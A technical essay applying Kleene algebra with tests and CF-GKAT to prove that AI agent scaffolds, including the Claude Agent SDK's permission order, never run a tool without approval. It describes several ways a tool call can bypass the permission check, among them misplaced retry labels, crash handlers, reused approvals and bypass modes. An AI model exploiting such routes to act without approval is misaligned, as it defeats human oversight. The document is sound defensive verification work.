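GKAT has no break, return or goto, so it cannot express some ordinary programs, even deterministic ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example "while t do {p; if ¬t then q else break}". Their system, control-flow GKAT (CF-GKAT), adds all three commands and an indicator variable. Their checker confirmed that this loop is equivalent to a version written only with labels and gotos, and to another that uses an indicator variable to track its position.

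A goto may lead anywhere in the program, so we can't work out the runs of a fragment containing one in isolation. CF-GKAT handles this by tagging each run of a fragment to record whether it ended normally, with a break, with a return or with a jump to some label. When one fragment follows another, only the runs that ended normally continue into the second. An enclosing loop turns a break into a normal ending. Jumps remain unresolved until the whole program is in place, and then each one continues with the runs that start at its label.

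Consider a scaffold that retries a tool after a timeout. Let t be the test that the tool has just timed out:

```
label r; k; if g then { x; if t then goto r } else d
```

A run in which the tool times out gets the tag "jump to r" and continues from there, so it goes through the check k again before the next x. Now move the label:

```
k; if g then { label r; x; if t then goto r } else d
```

Here the retry starts at x. The jump lands inside the branch, past the test g, so the tool runs a second time even if the first execution used up the approval. The KAT expressions are k (g x t k)* (g x ¬t + ¬g d) for the first program and k (g x (t x)* ¬t + ¬g d) for the second. In the second expression, the repeated x comes directly after t, with no k or g between them.

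Neither GKAT nor CF-GKAT has exceptions, but throwing one amounts to jumping to its handler. The translation therefore tests for failure after every action that can fail. If f means that the check crashed, a scaffold whose handler executes the call anyway becomes k (f x + ¬f (g x + ¬g d)), where the branch f x is the bypass. Writing the crash as 0 would discard the entire run, including the handler. An exception that ends the program should be translated as a return.

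Labels also limit what can be merged. Van Koevering, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *CF-GKAT*, a later paper with the same short title, compare "label ℓ; p" with "label k; p". Swapping one for the other breaks a program that contains "goto ℓ" elsewhere, even though a label itself does nothing. A translation therefore cannot turn a block that contains a label into a single action if a jump from outside the block leads to that label. Van Koevering and colleagues also add the continue command and the use of several indicators at once, which the first version lacked, and they use a stricter notion of equivalence that takes account of actions in runs that never finish.

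### The permission order of the Claude Agent SDK

The Claude Agent SDK is Anthropic's kit for building agents on the same loop as Claude Code. Where the example loop had the single symbol k, Anthropic's documentation describes up to six steps that a tool call passes through. Each step can decide whether the call runs, pass it to the next step, or send it to canUseTool, a callback function that the developer supplies.

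The actions s₁ to s₆ evaluate the six steps. The tests y (approve), n (refuse) and q (send to the callback) check the latest step's verdict. The action a records an approval and r records a refusal. The approval must be in force after a and not after r, so let A = a g and R = r ¬g. In *Outrunning Big KATs*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) also put an assertion straight after an action to encode what is known about its effect. The translation below is for a scaffold without mods, which are plugin components that can make their own permission decisions.

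| Step | Possible outcomes | Expression |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hooks | refuse, pass on | S₁ = s₁ (n R + ¬n S₂) |
| 2. Deny rules | refuse, pass on | S₂ = s₂ (n R + ¬n S₃) |
| 3. Ask rules | callback, pass on | S₃ = s₃ (q S₆ + ¬q S₄) |
| 4. Permission mode | approve, refuse, callback, pass on | S₄ = s₄ (y A + ¬y (n R + ¬n (q S₆ + ¬q S₅))) |
| 5. Allow rules | approve, pass on | S₅ = s₅ (y A + ¬y S₆) |
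| 6. Callback | approve, refuse | S₆ = s₆ (y A + ¬y R) |

Substituting S₁ for k gives the scaffold m (c S₁ (g x + ¬g d) m)* ¬c. Every branch is an if-then-else, so this is still a GKAT program. Written out in full, it contains S₆ three times, because calls reach the callback from steps 3, 4 and 5. In CF-GKAT, once is enough:

```
s1; if n then goto no;
s2; if n then goto no;
s3; if q then goto ask;
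s4; if y then goto yes; if n then goto no; if q then goto ask;
s5; if y then goto yes;
label ask; s6; if ¬y then goto no;
label yes; a; assert g; goto done;
label no; r; assert ¬g;
label done
```

The documentation lists many exceptions, and the expression can represent most of them without more symbols. A hook that exceeds its time limit blocks the call, whereas one that crashes normally passes it on. The expression already covers both cases because s₁ is uninterpreted, so n may be true or false after it. A hook's approval does not skip the deny and ask rules, so it belongs to s₄, together with the permission mode. In dontAsk mode, the kit refuses a call instead of prompting for it. The action s₆ stands for both this automatic refusal and the callback. Using one symbol for both adds runs in which dontAsk approves a call at step 6, but the rule allows those runs.

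A hook may also return "defer", which ends the turn so that the application can resume the call later. The translation needs a return after s₁ for this outcome. It must also cover resuming the call, which is a second entry point into the program.

The permission mode has only six values (default, dontAsk, acceptEdits, bypassPermissions, plan and auto), few enough to encode as an indicator, but it can change during a session. According to Anthropic, users can change the mode at any time, and approving a plan changes it too. Users can also edit the rules while the model is working, and the edit applies from the next tool call. An indicator set once at the start would exclude all runs with these changes. The uninterpreted actions s₂ to s₅ keep those runs because each action may return a different verdict on each pass through the loop.

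In auto mode, a second model reviews actions such as shell commands. The table places its verdict in s₄, but in some sessions the server does the review during the main model request, inside m. A hook that runs afterward can change the reviewed arguments. Anthropic says that Claude Code can deny the action in this case, and the expression represents that denial as a refusal at step 4.

This translation is based on the documentation, which changes. An earlier list in Anthropic's *Configure permissions* had five steps and left out the ask rules, which came before the mode according to a warning further down the same page. A proof about a deployed scaffold would have to start from the code of a particular version.

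In the table, all approvals also count the same. In bypassPermissions mode, step 4 approves almost every call that reaches it, and the resulting g is the same as if a person had read and approved the request. A developer may want their own callback to see every call. Anthropic warns that calls approved at an earlier step silently bypass any checks in the callback, and recommends putting such checks in a hook that runs before each tool call. To detect such a bypass, the translation needs one test for "the kit will execute this call" and another for "the callback approved it", and must use the second as g.

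## Stating the requirement as an equation

We can only use KAT to compare expressions, so we have to state the requirement that no tool call runs without an approval as a comparison. One way is to compare the scaffold's expression with an annotated expression, which is the same except that the test g is inserted directly before every x. If the two expressions are equal, the scaffold has no bypass.

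### The annotated expression

Inserting the test g before each x removes the runs that reach some x when no approval is in force, and leaves all other runs unchanged. The runs that the original expression has and the annotated one lacks are therefore exactly the bypasses.

For the example loop, the equation to prove is

m (c k (g x + ¬g d) m)* ¬c = m (c k (g g x + ¬g d) m)* ¬c.

One side of the equation has gg where the other has g, and the two are equal because Boolean tests are idempotent, so the proof takes one step. The proof is this short because the code reads the approval on the line immediately before the one that runs the tool.

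The scaffold whose error handler executes the call after a crash was k (f x + ¬f (g x + ¬g d)). Inserting g before each x gives k (f g x + ¬f (g g x + ¬g d)). The second inserted g disappears as before, but no law removes the first. The bypass is the run f¬g k f¬g x f¬g, which belongs to the original expression but not to the annotated one.

Inserting the tests with a program is safer than inserting them by hand. If someone overlooks an x, that x looks the same on both sides of the equation, so a bypass that ends in it goes unnoticed.

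The code may also test for approval a few steps before it runs the tool, as in the earlier example g p x, where p waits for a rate limit. The annotated version, g p g x, is not equal to it. If the code for p shows that waiting never withdraws an approval, we can assume g p ¬g = 0. Then

g p x = g p (g + ¬g) x = g p g x + g p ¬g x = g p g x.

### The precedent: a lock in a device driver

Kozen applied the method to a fragment of a device driver, a program that an operating system uses to control a piece of hardware. The driver uses a lock, and it hangs if it tries to acquire the lock when it already holds it or release it when it doesn't. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier can check a similar rule, SpinLock, which requires a driver that has acquired a lock to release it before acquiring it again.

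Almeida (2012), in *Decision Algorithms for Kleene Algebra with Tests and Hoare Logic*, cites a 2003 technical report by Kozen for the approach and adds that Kozen proved the equation in KAT-ML, an interactive theorem prover for KAT. Almeida then had an algorithm decide the same equation without human help. This is the program, with its symbols:

```
do {
    KeAcquireSpinLock();              // p₁
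    nPacketsOld = nPackets;           // p₂
    if (request) {                    // t₁
        request = request->next;      // p₃
        KeReleaseSpinLock();          // p₄
        nPackets++;                   // p₅
    }
} while (nPackets != nPacketsOld);    // t₂
KeReleaseSpinLock();                  // p₄
```

A do-while loop runs its body once before the first test, so "do p while b" translates to p (bp)* ¬b. The driver becomes

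e = p₁ p₂ (t₁ p₃ p₄ p₅ + ¬t₁) (t₂ p₁ p₂ (t₁ p₃ p₄ p₅ + ¬t₁))* ¬t₂ p₄.

The annotation needs a new test, t₀, which is true when the driver holds the lock. The code never reads it. Every p₁ gets ¬t₀ in front of it, and every p₄ gets t₀:

e′ = ¬t₀ p₁ p₂ (t₁ p₃ t₀ p₄ p₅ + ¬t₁) (t₂ ¬t₀ p₁ p₂ (t₁ p₃ t₀ p₄ p₅ + ¬t₁))* ¬t₂ t₀ p₄.

The driver starts without the lock, so the goal is ¬t₀ e = ¬t₀ e′. This does not follow from the axioms alone, so Almeida adds ten assumptions:

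| Assumptions | Reason |
|---|---|
| p₁ = p₁ t₀ | acquiring the lock means holding it |
| p₄ = p₄ ¬t₀ | releasing the lock means no longer holding it |
| p₂ = p₂ ¬t₂ | copying the counter makes the two values equal |
| ¬t₂ p₅ = ¬t₂ p₅ t₂ | adding 1 to one of two equal values makes them differ |
| t₀ p₂ = p₂ t₀, t₀ p₃ = p₃ t₀, t₀ p₅ = p₅ t₀ | these steps do not affect the lock |
| t₂ p₁ = p₁ t₂, t₂ p₃ = p₃ t₂, t₂ p₄ = p₄ t₂ | these steps do not affect whether the values differ |

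We can see why the equation holds by following the two tests through one round of the loop in which there is a request:

| After | Driver holds the lock (t₀) | Values differ (t₂) |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | yes | unknown |
| p₂ | yes | no |
| p₃ | yes | no |
| p₄ | no | no |
| p₅ | no | yes |

If there is no request, the round ends after p₂, with the lock held and the values equal. Either way, the driver holds the lock at the end of a round exactly when the values are equal. The loop repeats only if the values differ, so the driver can safely acquire the lock, and ends only if they are equal, so the driver can safely release it.

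The assumption t₂ p₁ = p₁ t₂ is unnecessary, because p₂ makes the values equal whatever p₁ did. The proof does need t₂ p₄ = p₄ t₂, which fails if another thread can lower nPackets by 1 as soon as the lock is free. The increment in p₅ can then make the values equal again, in which case the driver leaves the loop and releases a lock it doesn't hold.

Microsoft's rule also requires the driver to have released every lock by the time certain routines end. For the fragment, we can write this requirement as ¬t₀ e = ¬t₀ e ¬t₀, which follows directly from p₄ = p₄ ¬t₀.

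### When g means that a check ran

In the driver, t₀ gets its meaning only from the assumptions, because no code reads it. The example loop needed no assumptions, but its equation proves only that g is true whenever x runs, not what made g true.

Suppose a programmer decides to save time by skipping the check if an approval already exists:

```
if not approved(reply):          # ¬g
    check_permission(reply)      # k
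```

The loop body is now (g + ¬g k)(g x + ¬g d) m. Since the code still tests g directly before x, the annotated expression is still equal to the original. But one of the runs is

¬c¬g m c¬g k cg x cg m cg x cg m ¬c¬g,

in which the approval of the first call is still in force when the model proposes the second, and the second x runs without a check.

To conclude that the check approved this particular call, we need assumptions about how approvals begin and end. The following are enough. The first assumption applies to the start of the run, so we write ¬g in front of both expressions, as in the driver proof. We choose one of the last two rows for x.

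| Assumption | Meaning | Example of code that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| ¬g at the start | a run begins with no approval | a resumed session restores saved approvals |
| m g = 0 | a new proposal cancels the old approval | an approval covers the rest of the run |
| ¬g p g = 0 for every action p except k | only the check grants approval | a tool writes to the approval record |
| x g = 0 | an approval is single-use | the record stays set after the tool runs |
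| g x ¬g = 0 | an approval lasts until something else cancels it | the tool wrapper clears the record |

Suppose that g is true just before some x in a run that satisfies these assumptions. The run began with g false, so there was a last moment before x at which g was false. The next action made g true, so it was k. No m has run since then, because every m leaves g false and g has stayed true. The check therefore ran after the latest proposal, and its approval is still in force. If approvals are single-use, no other x has run since the check either.

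The choice between the last two rows determines whether an unchecked retry counts as a bypass, as with the security automaton. With such a retry, the equation fails under x g = 0 but can hold under g x ¬g = 0.

We assume m g = 0 because m changes the pending call, and an approval of one call should not carry over to another. If one reply contains several calls and an action p takes the next one from the list, p must also cancel the approval, so we add p g = 0.

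Assumptions never make an equation harder to prove, because they only remove runs from both sides. For the scaffold that skips the check, assuming m g = 0 removes the run with the unchecked second call. This assumption is correct if the real code clears the approval after every model call, in which case skipping the check does no harm. Otherwise, the scaffold can still perform that run, and the assumption has wrongly excluded a real bypass.

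### Inclusion in the runs of an automaton

The assumptions largely reproduce the transition table of the two-state security automaton for "no tool call without an approval". For example, m g = 0 corresponds to the entry that sends the automaton to "no approval" after a new proposal. We can therefore also state the requirement using an expression P for all the runs that the automaton accepts. The requirement is then e ≤ P, where e is the scaffold's expression. This inequality is shorthand for the equation e + P = P.

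For the actions of the example loop, with approvals that last until the next proposal, the expression is

- L = x + d + k g
- T = m + d + k ¬g + k g L* (m + k ¬g)
- P = T* (1 + k g L*)

L contains the steps that keep the automaton in "approved". T contains the steps that keep it in "no approval" and the round trips from "no approval" to "approved" and back. A permitted run consists of any number of the steps and round trips in T, and it may end while the automaton is in "approved". For single-use approvals, x moves from L to the final bracket of T, and that bracket becomes (m + k ¬g + x).

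The example loop satisfies e ≤ P without any assumptions:

1. The first model call is in T, so m ≤ T.
2. A round with an approved call is one round trip. Tests are at most 1 and x ≤ L*, so c k g x m ≤ k g L* m ≤ T.
3. A round with a refused call consists of three steps in "no approval", so c k ¬g d m ≤ T T T.
4. The whole loop is therefore at most T*, and T* ≤ P.

The scaffold that skips the check fails this test. One of its runs begins with m cg x, but the automaton is in "no approval" after m and has no transition for x. The annotated expression couldn't detect this without further facts, because it relies on the scaffold's record of approvals. The automaton tracks approvals separately and reads g only directly after k. If the scaffold clears its record after every model call, the failure is a false alarm, and adding m g = 0 removes it.

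The inclusion is therefore easier to use when the scaffold's record of approvals is missing or hard to interpret. It also suits requirements with several stages, such as a rule that an agent may send nothing after reading a confidential file until a person has reviewed the message. Each stage needs another state in the automaton, whereas the annotated expression would need a new test with its own assumptions. Mistakes are also less dangerous, because if someone omits an action from P, every run that contains it violates the inclusion. This causes a false alarm rather than a missed bypass.

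The annotated expression is easier to use when the code reads a reliable record shortly before each tool call, as in the example loop. It can also be used in GKAT, because both sides of the annotated equation are GKAT programs. The inclusion can't be written in GKAT, which has neither inequalities nor the free choice that P contains. The related form be = bec expresses a Hoare triple, and Smolka and colleagues proved that the GKAT axioms are enough to derive every equation of this form that holds for guarded strings.

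### Removing the assumptions

A procedure that decides KAT equations takes two expressions and no assumptions, so we have to build the assumptions into the expressions. All those used so far can take the form r = 0, apart from the condition at the start, which is already part of the expressions:

- p = pb becomes p¬b = 0.
- bp = bpc becomes bp¬c = 0.
- bp = pb becomes two equations, bp¬b = 0 and ¬bpb = 0.

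The third conversion works because a test commutes with an action exactly when the action cannot change whether the test is true. If bp¬b and ¬bpb are both 0, then bp and pb both equal bpb. The assumptions r₁ = 0, r₂ = 0 and so on combine into the single assumption r₁ + r₂ + … = 0, because a sum is 0 only if every term is. The ten assumptions about the driver become a sum of sixteen terms.

Let u be (p₁ + … + pₙ)*, where p₁ to pₙ are all the primitive actions, so that u allows every possible run. The theorem that removes assumptions is then as follows:

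e₁ = e₂ follows from r = 0 exactly when e₁ + uru = e₂ + uru holds without assumptions.

Adding the term uru to both sides of the equation eliminates the assumption r = 0. This term contains every run that violates the assumption, whatever comes before or after the violation, so the two sides then agree on all such runs. Any remaining difference must be a run that respects the assumption. Hardin, in *Modularizing the Elimination of r=0 in Kleene Algebra*, credits this method to Cohen, with extensions by Kozen and Smith.

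In one direction, if r = 0, then uru = 0 and the added terms vanish. For the other direction, we treat two sets of guarded strings as equal if they differ only in strings from uru. The resulting algebra still obeys the laws of KAT, because extending a string that contains a violation gives another string that contains it. In this algebra, r = 0. So if e₁ = e₂ follows from r = 0, it holds here too, which means that e₁ and e₂ differ at most in strings from uru.

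For the example loop with single-use approvals, r is m g + x g + ¬g d g and u is (m + k + x + d)*. If e is the loop and e′ the annotated expression, the equation to decide is

¬g e + uru = ¬g e′ + uru.

Pous also provides Coq tools for using assumptions of this kind. Cohen (2014) notes in *Hypothesis Elimination in Kleene Semirings* that the problem is still in PSPACE with these assumptions, so the memory required grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. Cohen also showed that the assumptions can be removed in a weaker algebra without the laws p0 = 0 and 0p = 0. Dropping p0 = 0 may help in studying unfinished runs.

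Another option is to leave the expressions unchanged and restrict which runs count. *Deciding KAT and Hoare Logic with Derivatives* (Almeida, Broda and Moreira, 2012) adapts the decision procedure so that it never generates a run that violates an assumption. Given bp¬c = 0, for instance, if b is true in the atom before the action p, then c must be true in the atom after it. The procedure also accepts assumptions of the form b ≤ c, where b and c are tests, and drops every atom that violates one. If a scaffold has one test for "the call only reads" and another for "the call writes", such an assumption removes all the atoms in which both are true.

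In GKAT the term uru is unavailable, because u repeats a free choice. For an assumption about a single action, bp¬c = 0, we can instead replace every p on both sides by

if b then {p; assert c} else p,

which is bpc + ¬bp in KAT. The new equation holds without assumptions exactly when the old one follows from the assumption:

- Under the assumption, bp = bpc, so the replacement equals bp + ¬bp, which is p. If the new equation holds, so does the old one.
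- The replacement itself always satisfies the assumption, since b(bpc + ¬bp)¬c = bpc¬c = 0. If the old equation holds for every action that satisfies the assumption, it also holds for the replacement, and this is the new equation.

In the example loop, m becomes "m; assert ¬g", and with single-use approvals x becomes "x; assert ¬g". The refusal d becomes "if ¬g then {d; assert ¬g} else d". If an action has several assumptions, we repeat the replacement for each one, though this multiplies the copies of p. The translation of the Claude Agent SDK's permission order already used the simplest case, an assertion directly after the action that records an approval.

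Some useful assumptions don't have the form r = 0. Hardin shows how to remove cp = c, even in combination with other assumptions. This equation means that p has no effect if c is already true. One example is g k = g, which means that checking a call that already has an approval changes nothing. This assumption is unsuitable for a proof about whether the check ran, even if it correctly describes what k does to the scaffold's memory. It implies g + ¬g k = g k + ¬g k = k, so the scaffold that skips the check when there is already an approval becomes equal to the one that always runs it.

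### Actions that commute

Two actions p and q commute, written pq = qp, if their order makes no difference. This assumption looks much like bp = pb, but in general no algorithm can decide whether two expressions are equivalent under it. Comparing the annotated expression with the original rarely requires it, since both perform the same actions in the same order. It matters more when comparing two versions of a scaffold, such as one that writes a log entry before the loop and one that writes it afterwards. *Partial Reductions for Kleene Algebra with Linear Hypotheses* (Chung and Kappé, 2026) gives an example of this form, in which "q; while b do p" is equivalent to "(while b do p); q" if q commutes with p and does not affect b.

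In *On the Complexity of Reasoning in Kleene Algebra* (1997), Kozen studied star-continuous Kleene algebras, in which p* is roughly the limit of the finite repetitions of p. Deciding which equations hold in all of them, given that certain actions commute, is as hard as deciding which programs never halt.

This did not settle which equations follow from the axioms. A computer can list those equations by going through every possible proof, but no program can list all the programs that never halt. Azevedo de Amorim, Zhang and Gaboardi (2024) point out in *Kleene algebra with commutativity conditions is undecidable* that the two sets of equations must therefore differ. The question about the axioms stayed open for almost 30 years, until Kuznetsov proved in 2023 that no algorithm can decide which equations follow from them. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues found a proof independently.

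Their proof starts from a machine with two counters, which can compute anything an ordinary computer can. For each machine and input, they construct an inequality that holds if the machine accepts the input and fails if the machine halts and rejects it. An algorithm for deciding such inequalities could distinguish these two cases for every machine, but a standard diagonal argument shows that no algorithm can. Unlike Kuznetsov's proof, theirs doesn't use the induction rules for the star, so the result also covers weaker systems.

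For Kleene algebra without tests, Xu, Zhou and colleagues proved in *Kleene Algebra with Transitive Commutativity Conditions* (2026) that the problem is decidable if and only if commutation is transitive, meaning that whenever p commutes with q and q with r, p also commutes with r. A single commuting pair meets this condition. Three actions are enough to violate it, and then no algorithm can decide in every case even whether an expression allows all sequences of actions.

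A scaffold can easily violate the condition. For example, writing a log entry might commute with both the model call m and the permission check k, but m and k don't commute with each other, because the check has to examine what the model just proposed. The negative result also holds for KAT, because KAT proves nothing new about expressions without tests. The positive result needs a separate argument once tests are involved, even for a single commuting pair.

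Undecidability means no algorithm works for all expressions, but a particular equation may still be provable. Chung and Kappé describe a construction that builds the effect of the assumptions into the automaton for each expression. If the resulting automata are finite, comparing them shows whether the equation holds, even for assumptions under which the general problem is undecidable.

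## Deciding the equation by machine

Once the assumptions are part of the expressions, a computer has to check whether the two expressions have the same guarded strings. A loop may have infinitely many strings, so the computer reads both expressions one action at a time and tracks what remains of each, rather than going through the strings one by one. An expression has only finitely many different remainders, so the comparison always ends.

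### Derivatives

The derivative of an expression e by an atom α and an action p is what remains of e after a first step that starts in α and performs p. Its guarded strings are all the strings w for which αpw is a guarded string of e. We also need to know when a run may stop. An expression accepts the atom α if α on its own is one of its guarded strings. Pous (2014), in *Symbolic Algorithms for Language Equivalence and Kleene Algebra with Tests*, gives rules for computing both:

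| Expression | Accepts α? | Derivative by α and p |
|---|---|---|
| action q | no | 1 if q is p, otherwise 0 |
| test b | if b is true in α | 0 |
| e + f | if e or f does | (derivative of e) + (derivative of f) |
| ef | if both do | (derivative of e) f, plus the derivative of f if e accepts α |
| e* | yes | (derivative of e) e* |

The sequence ef has an extra term because e may finish without doing anything, and then the first action comes from f.

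As an example, take the loop (c k g x m)* ¬c, the atom c¬g and the action k:

1. The star accepts every atom, so the rule for sequences gives two terms. One is the derivative of the star followed by ¬c. The other is the derivative of ¬c, which is 0.
2. The derivative of the star is the derivative of c k g x m, followed by the star itself.
3. The test c is true in the atom, so k can come first, and g x m remains.

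The derivative by k is g x m (c k g x m)* ¬c. After the permission check, the program has to pass the test g, run the tool and call the model before it returns to the loop. If c were false in the atom, the derivative would be 0.

The computer has to simplify derivatives as it computes them, for example by replacing p + p with p, because otherwise the derivatives of an expression might never stop growing. Partial derivatives avoid this by collecting the terms of the sum in a set. Almeida and colleagues proved that every KAT expression has only finitely many partial derivatives, so their procedure always terminates.

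### Comparing two expressions

A relation between expressions is a bisimulation if, whenever it relates e to f, e and f accept the same atoms and, for every atom and action, it also relates the derivative of e to the derivative of f.

Two expressions have the same guarded strings exactly when some bisimulation relates them. If one does, reading the same string from both expressions always leads to another related pair, so either both accept the string or neither does. Conversely, the relation "has the same guarded strings as" is a bisimulation.

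The algorithm tries to build a bisimulation that relates e to e′:

1. Put the pair (e, e′) on a list.
2. Take a pair from the list. If the pairs recorded so far already imply that its two members are equal, skip it.
3. Compare the atoms that the two members accept. If they differ, stop, because e and e′ are not equal. The atoms and actions that led to this pair form a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, record the pair as equal and add its pairs of derivatives to the list, one for each atom and action.
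5. If the list is empty, e and e′ are equal. If not, return to step 2.

In step 4, the algorithm records two expressions as equal before checking their derivatives. This is safe because if the expressions differed, some finite string would match only one of them, and following that string would lead to a pair that fails step 3.

For step 2, the algorithm uses union-find, a data structure that sorts items into groups and can merge two groups, or check whether two items share a group, in almost constant time. If the algorithm has recorded that e₁ equals f and that e₂ equals f, all three are in one group, and it can skip the pair (e₁, e₂). Every recorded pair merges two groups, so with n expressions the algorithm records at most n − 1 pairs.

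With a small change, the algorithm can decide inclusions such as e ≤ P, where P describes the runs a security automaton accepts. Step 3 then stops only if the left member accepts an atom that the right member does not. Inclusion is not symmetric, so step 2 can no longer use union-find and can skip only pairs it has already seen. Alternatively, we can leave the algorithm unchanged and check e + P = P.

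### A run by hand

Suppose that a scaffold's permission check raises an exception when it refuses a call. The scaffold then needs no branch for refusals:

```
def run_agent(conversation):
    reply = call_model(conversation)        # m
    while has_tool_call(reply):             # c
        require_permission(reply)           # k
        result = run_tool(reply)            # x
        conversation.append(result)
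        reply = call_model(conversation)    # m
    return reply
```

The scaffold is m (c k x m)* ¬c, and the annotated expression is m (c k g x m)* ¬c. The code never reads g, so the proof needs an assumption about k. Here it is k¬g = 0, since the check returns normally only if it has approved the call. We build this in by replacing k with kg on both sides:

m (c k g x m)* ¬c = m (c k g g x m)* ¬c

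The replacement discards every run that ends in a refusal. If nothing catches the exception, the analysis still covers every tool call. No call can follow the refusal, and any call before it also occurs in a run where the model's next reply is an answer to the user.

A person can see that the equation holds, because gg = g. The algorithm doesn't need to notice this. It finds three pairs:

| Pair | Left | Right | Position in the code |
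|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m (c k g x m)* ¬c | m (c k g g x m)* ¬c | before a model call |
| 2 | (c k g x m)* ¬c | (c k g g x m)* ¬c | after a model call |
| 3 | g x m (c k g x m)* ¬c | g g x m (c k g g x m)* ¬c | after the check |

Both programs are deterministic, so only one thing can happen for each atom. The program stops successfully (accepts), performs one particular action, or can do neither (rejects). With the tests c and g there are four atoms, which makes twelve comparisons:

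| Pair | c g | c¬g | ¬c g | ¬c¬g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m, then pair 2 | m, then pair 2 | m, then pair 2 | m, then pair 2 |
| 2 | k, then pair 3 | k, then pair 3 | accept | accept |
| 3 | x, then pair 1 | reject | x, then pair 1 | reject |

Both sides agree in all twelve cases. x leads back to pair 1, which the algorithm has already recorded, so the list is now empty and the equation holds. The twelve comparisons cover conversations of any length because every pass through the loop returns to the same three pairs.

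In one of these cases, c is false after the check and the tool runs anyway. The real check probably can't change whether the reply contains a tool call, but k is uninterpreted, so the expression includes runs in which it does.

Without the assumption about k, the third pair would be x m (c k x m)* ¬c and g x m (c k g x m)* ¬c. If g is false, the left side can perform x, but the derivative of the right side is 0. The algorithm continues with m (c k x m)* ¬c on the left and 0 on the right. After one more m, the left side accepts ¬c¬g, whereas 0 accepts nothing, so the algorithm stops. The steps it took spell out the counterexample

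¬c¬g m c¬g k c¬g x c¬g m ¬c¬g,

in which the check returns without approving the call and the tool runs anyway. Whether the real scaffold can do this depends on the code for k.

### States that can never finish

In that example, the two sides already differed at x, but the algorithm had to go on for another step because a difference in actions matters only if the run can still finish. The programs "while 1 do p" and "while 1 do q" perform different actions, yet they are equal because neither has any guarded strings. The algorithm for KAT finds them equal without special treatment, because it compares only which atoms the two sides accept, and neither loop ever accepts one.

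GKAT programs are deterministic, so an algorithm can save work by comparing the next actions directly, as in the table of twelve cases. But it would wrongly report that the two endless loops differ unless it also detected dead states, from which no run can finish.

The original algorithm by Smolka and colleagues looks for all dead states first and turns every step into a dead state into a rejection. It must therefore build the complete automaton for both programs before it compares anything, even if they differ at the first step. In *Outrunning Big KATs*, Zhang and colleagues postpone the search until the comparison finds a mismatch:

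- If one side performs an action and the other rejects, the first side must have moved to a dead state.
- If the sides perform different actions, both must have moved to dead states.
- If one side accepts and the other doesn't, the programs differ.

To check whether a state is dead, the algorithm searches the states reachable from it. If any of them accepts an atom, the programs differ. Otherwise all the states it visited are dead, and the algorithm records them so that it never searches them again.

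This usually saves work. In one of the paper's examples, the two automata have seven states in total. The original algorithm goes through all seven and then compares the six that are not dead, while the new one goes through the seven only once. The original can be faster if there are many dead states. For two automata consisting entirely of dead states, the original needed seven checks and the new one nine.

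If we skip the search and treat no state as dead, the same algorithm decides a stricter equivalence that distinguishes the two endless loops. This distinction can matter for a scaffold that never shuts down.

### What the decision costs

Deciding whether two KAT expressions are equal is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary regular expressions, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

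Free choice is one reason the comparison is hard. Consider the expression (p + q)* p (p + q)(p + q)(p + q), whose runs have p as the fourth action from the end. Because the length of a run isn't given in advance, the algorithm has to track which of the last four actions were p. That takes 2⁴ = 16 states, and each further copy of (p + q) at the end doubles the number. GKAT has no free choice, and Smolka and colleagues showed that the automaton for a GKAT program grows only linearly with the program, so the comparison takes nearly linear time if the number of tests is fixed.

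The number of tests is the other source, and it also affects GKAT. Each new test doubles the number of atoms, so 20 tests give 1,048,576 atoms. With 20 tests instead of two, the scaffold above would still have three pairs, but the algorithm would make 3,145,728 comparisons instead of twelve.

Almeida and colleagues measured this effect. They generated 10,000 random expressions for each setting and compared each expression with itself. For expressions of 50 symbols, the averages were:

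| Actions and tests to choose from | Pairs recorded | Time per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of each | 7.35 | 0.0097 seconds |
| 10 of each | 8.30 | 0.505 seconds |
| 15 of each | 8.47 | 6.46 seconds |

The number of pairs hardly changed, but the time rose more than 600-fold. Comparisons between different expressions took 55 seconds on average in the last setting, although most failed at the first pair. The atoms in these comparisons had to cover the tests of both expressions.

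A hand-written translation is unlikely to run into this problem. The one for the Claude Agent SDK's permission order, including the surrounding loop, has five tests (c, g, y, n and q), which give only 32 atoms. But a front end that turns every condition in the source code into a test could easily produce hundreds of tests.

The treatment of assumptions also affects the cost. Adding the term uru to both sides makes the algorithm follow sequences of actions that neither program would ever perform. Building the assumptions into the derivatives avoids this. Almeida counted the recorded pairs for both methods on three small correctness proofs:

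| Program | With the term uru | With built-in assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| triples a number | 10 | 3 |
| finds the larger of two numbers | 6 | 2 |
| computes a factorial | 17 | 5 |

These programs are tiny, and Almeida and colleagues say that they have not compared the two methods thoroughly.

### Decision diagrams

Most of the comparisons for different atoms are repeats. In the table of twelve cases, all four entries for pair 1 are the same, and the entries for pair 3 depend only on g. Symbolic algorithms group atoms that have the same outcome and handle them together.

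Pous does this with binary decision diagrams. Each node holds a test and has two arrows, one for "true" and one for "false". The arrows eventually lead to a leaf, which here contains the expression that remains. The diagram omits any node whose arrows both lead to the same place, and it stores identical parts only once. For pair 3 and the action x, the left side's diagram has a single node, g. Its "true" arrow leads to the left member of pair 1, and its "false" arrow leads to 0. The test c doesn't appear because it makes no difference at this point, and neither would another 18 such tests.

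To compare two expressions, the algorithm walks down both diagrams at the same time and collects the pairs of leaves it reaches. In Pous's example with two states and three tests, the plain algorithm adds eight pairs to its list, one for each atom, but only three of them are distinct. It then adds the same eight for each new pair, so the list grows to 20 before it empties. With diagrams, the algorithm adds only the three distinct pairs.

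Pous applies union-find to the nodes of the diagrams as well as to the expressions in their leaves. On 100 pairs of equal random expressions with seven tests and seven actions, this reduced the number of acceptance comparisons from 7,363 to 4,322 with partial derivatives, and from 20,167 to 10,255 with ordinary derivatives.

Diagrams have a weakness, however. For some conditions, even the smallest diagram is exponentially large in the number of tests.

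### Formulas and a SAT solver

Zhang and colleagues keep the conditions as formulas and never expand them into atoms. Each state has a list of formulas that exclude one another, and each formula leads either to acceptance or to an action and a next state. Any atom that satisfies none of them leads to rejection. For the scaffold above, the twelve cases shrink to five:

- Pair 1: m in every case.
- Pair 2: k if c, accept if ¬c.
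- Pair 3: x if g, reject if ¬g.

The algorithm first checks that both sides accept under equivalent formulas. Then, for each formula on one side and each formula on the other, it uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, to check whether both can hold at once. If they can't, there is nothing to compare. If they can and the actions agree, the two next states form a new pair. If the actions differ, the algorithm searches for dead states as before. It generates states only when it needs them, so it can stop at the first genuine difference.

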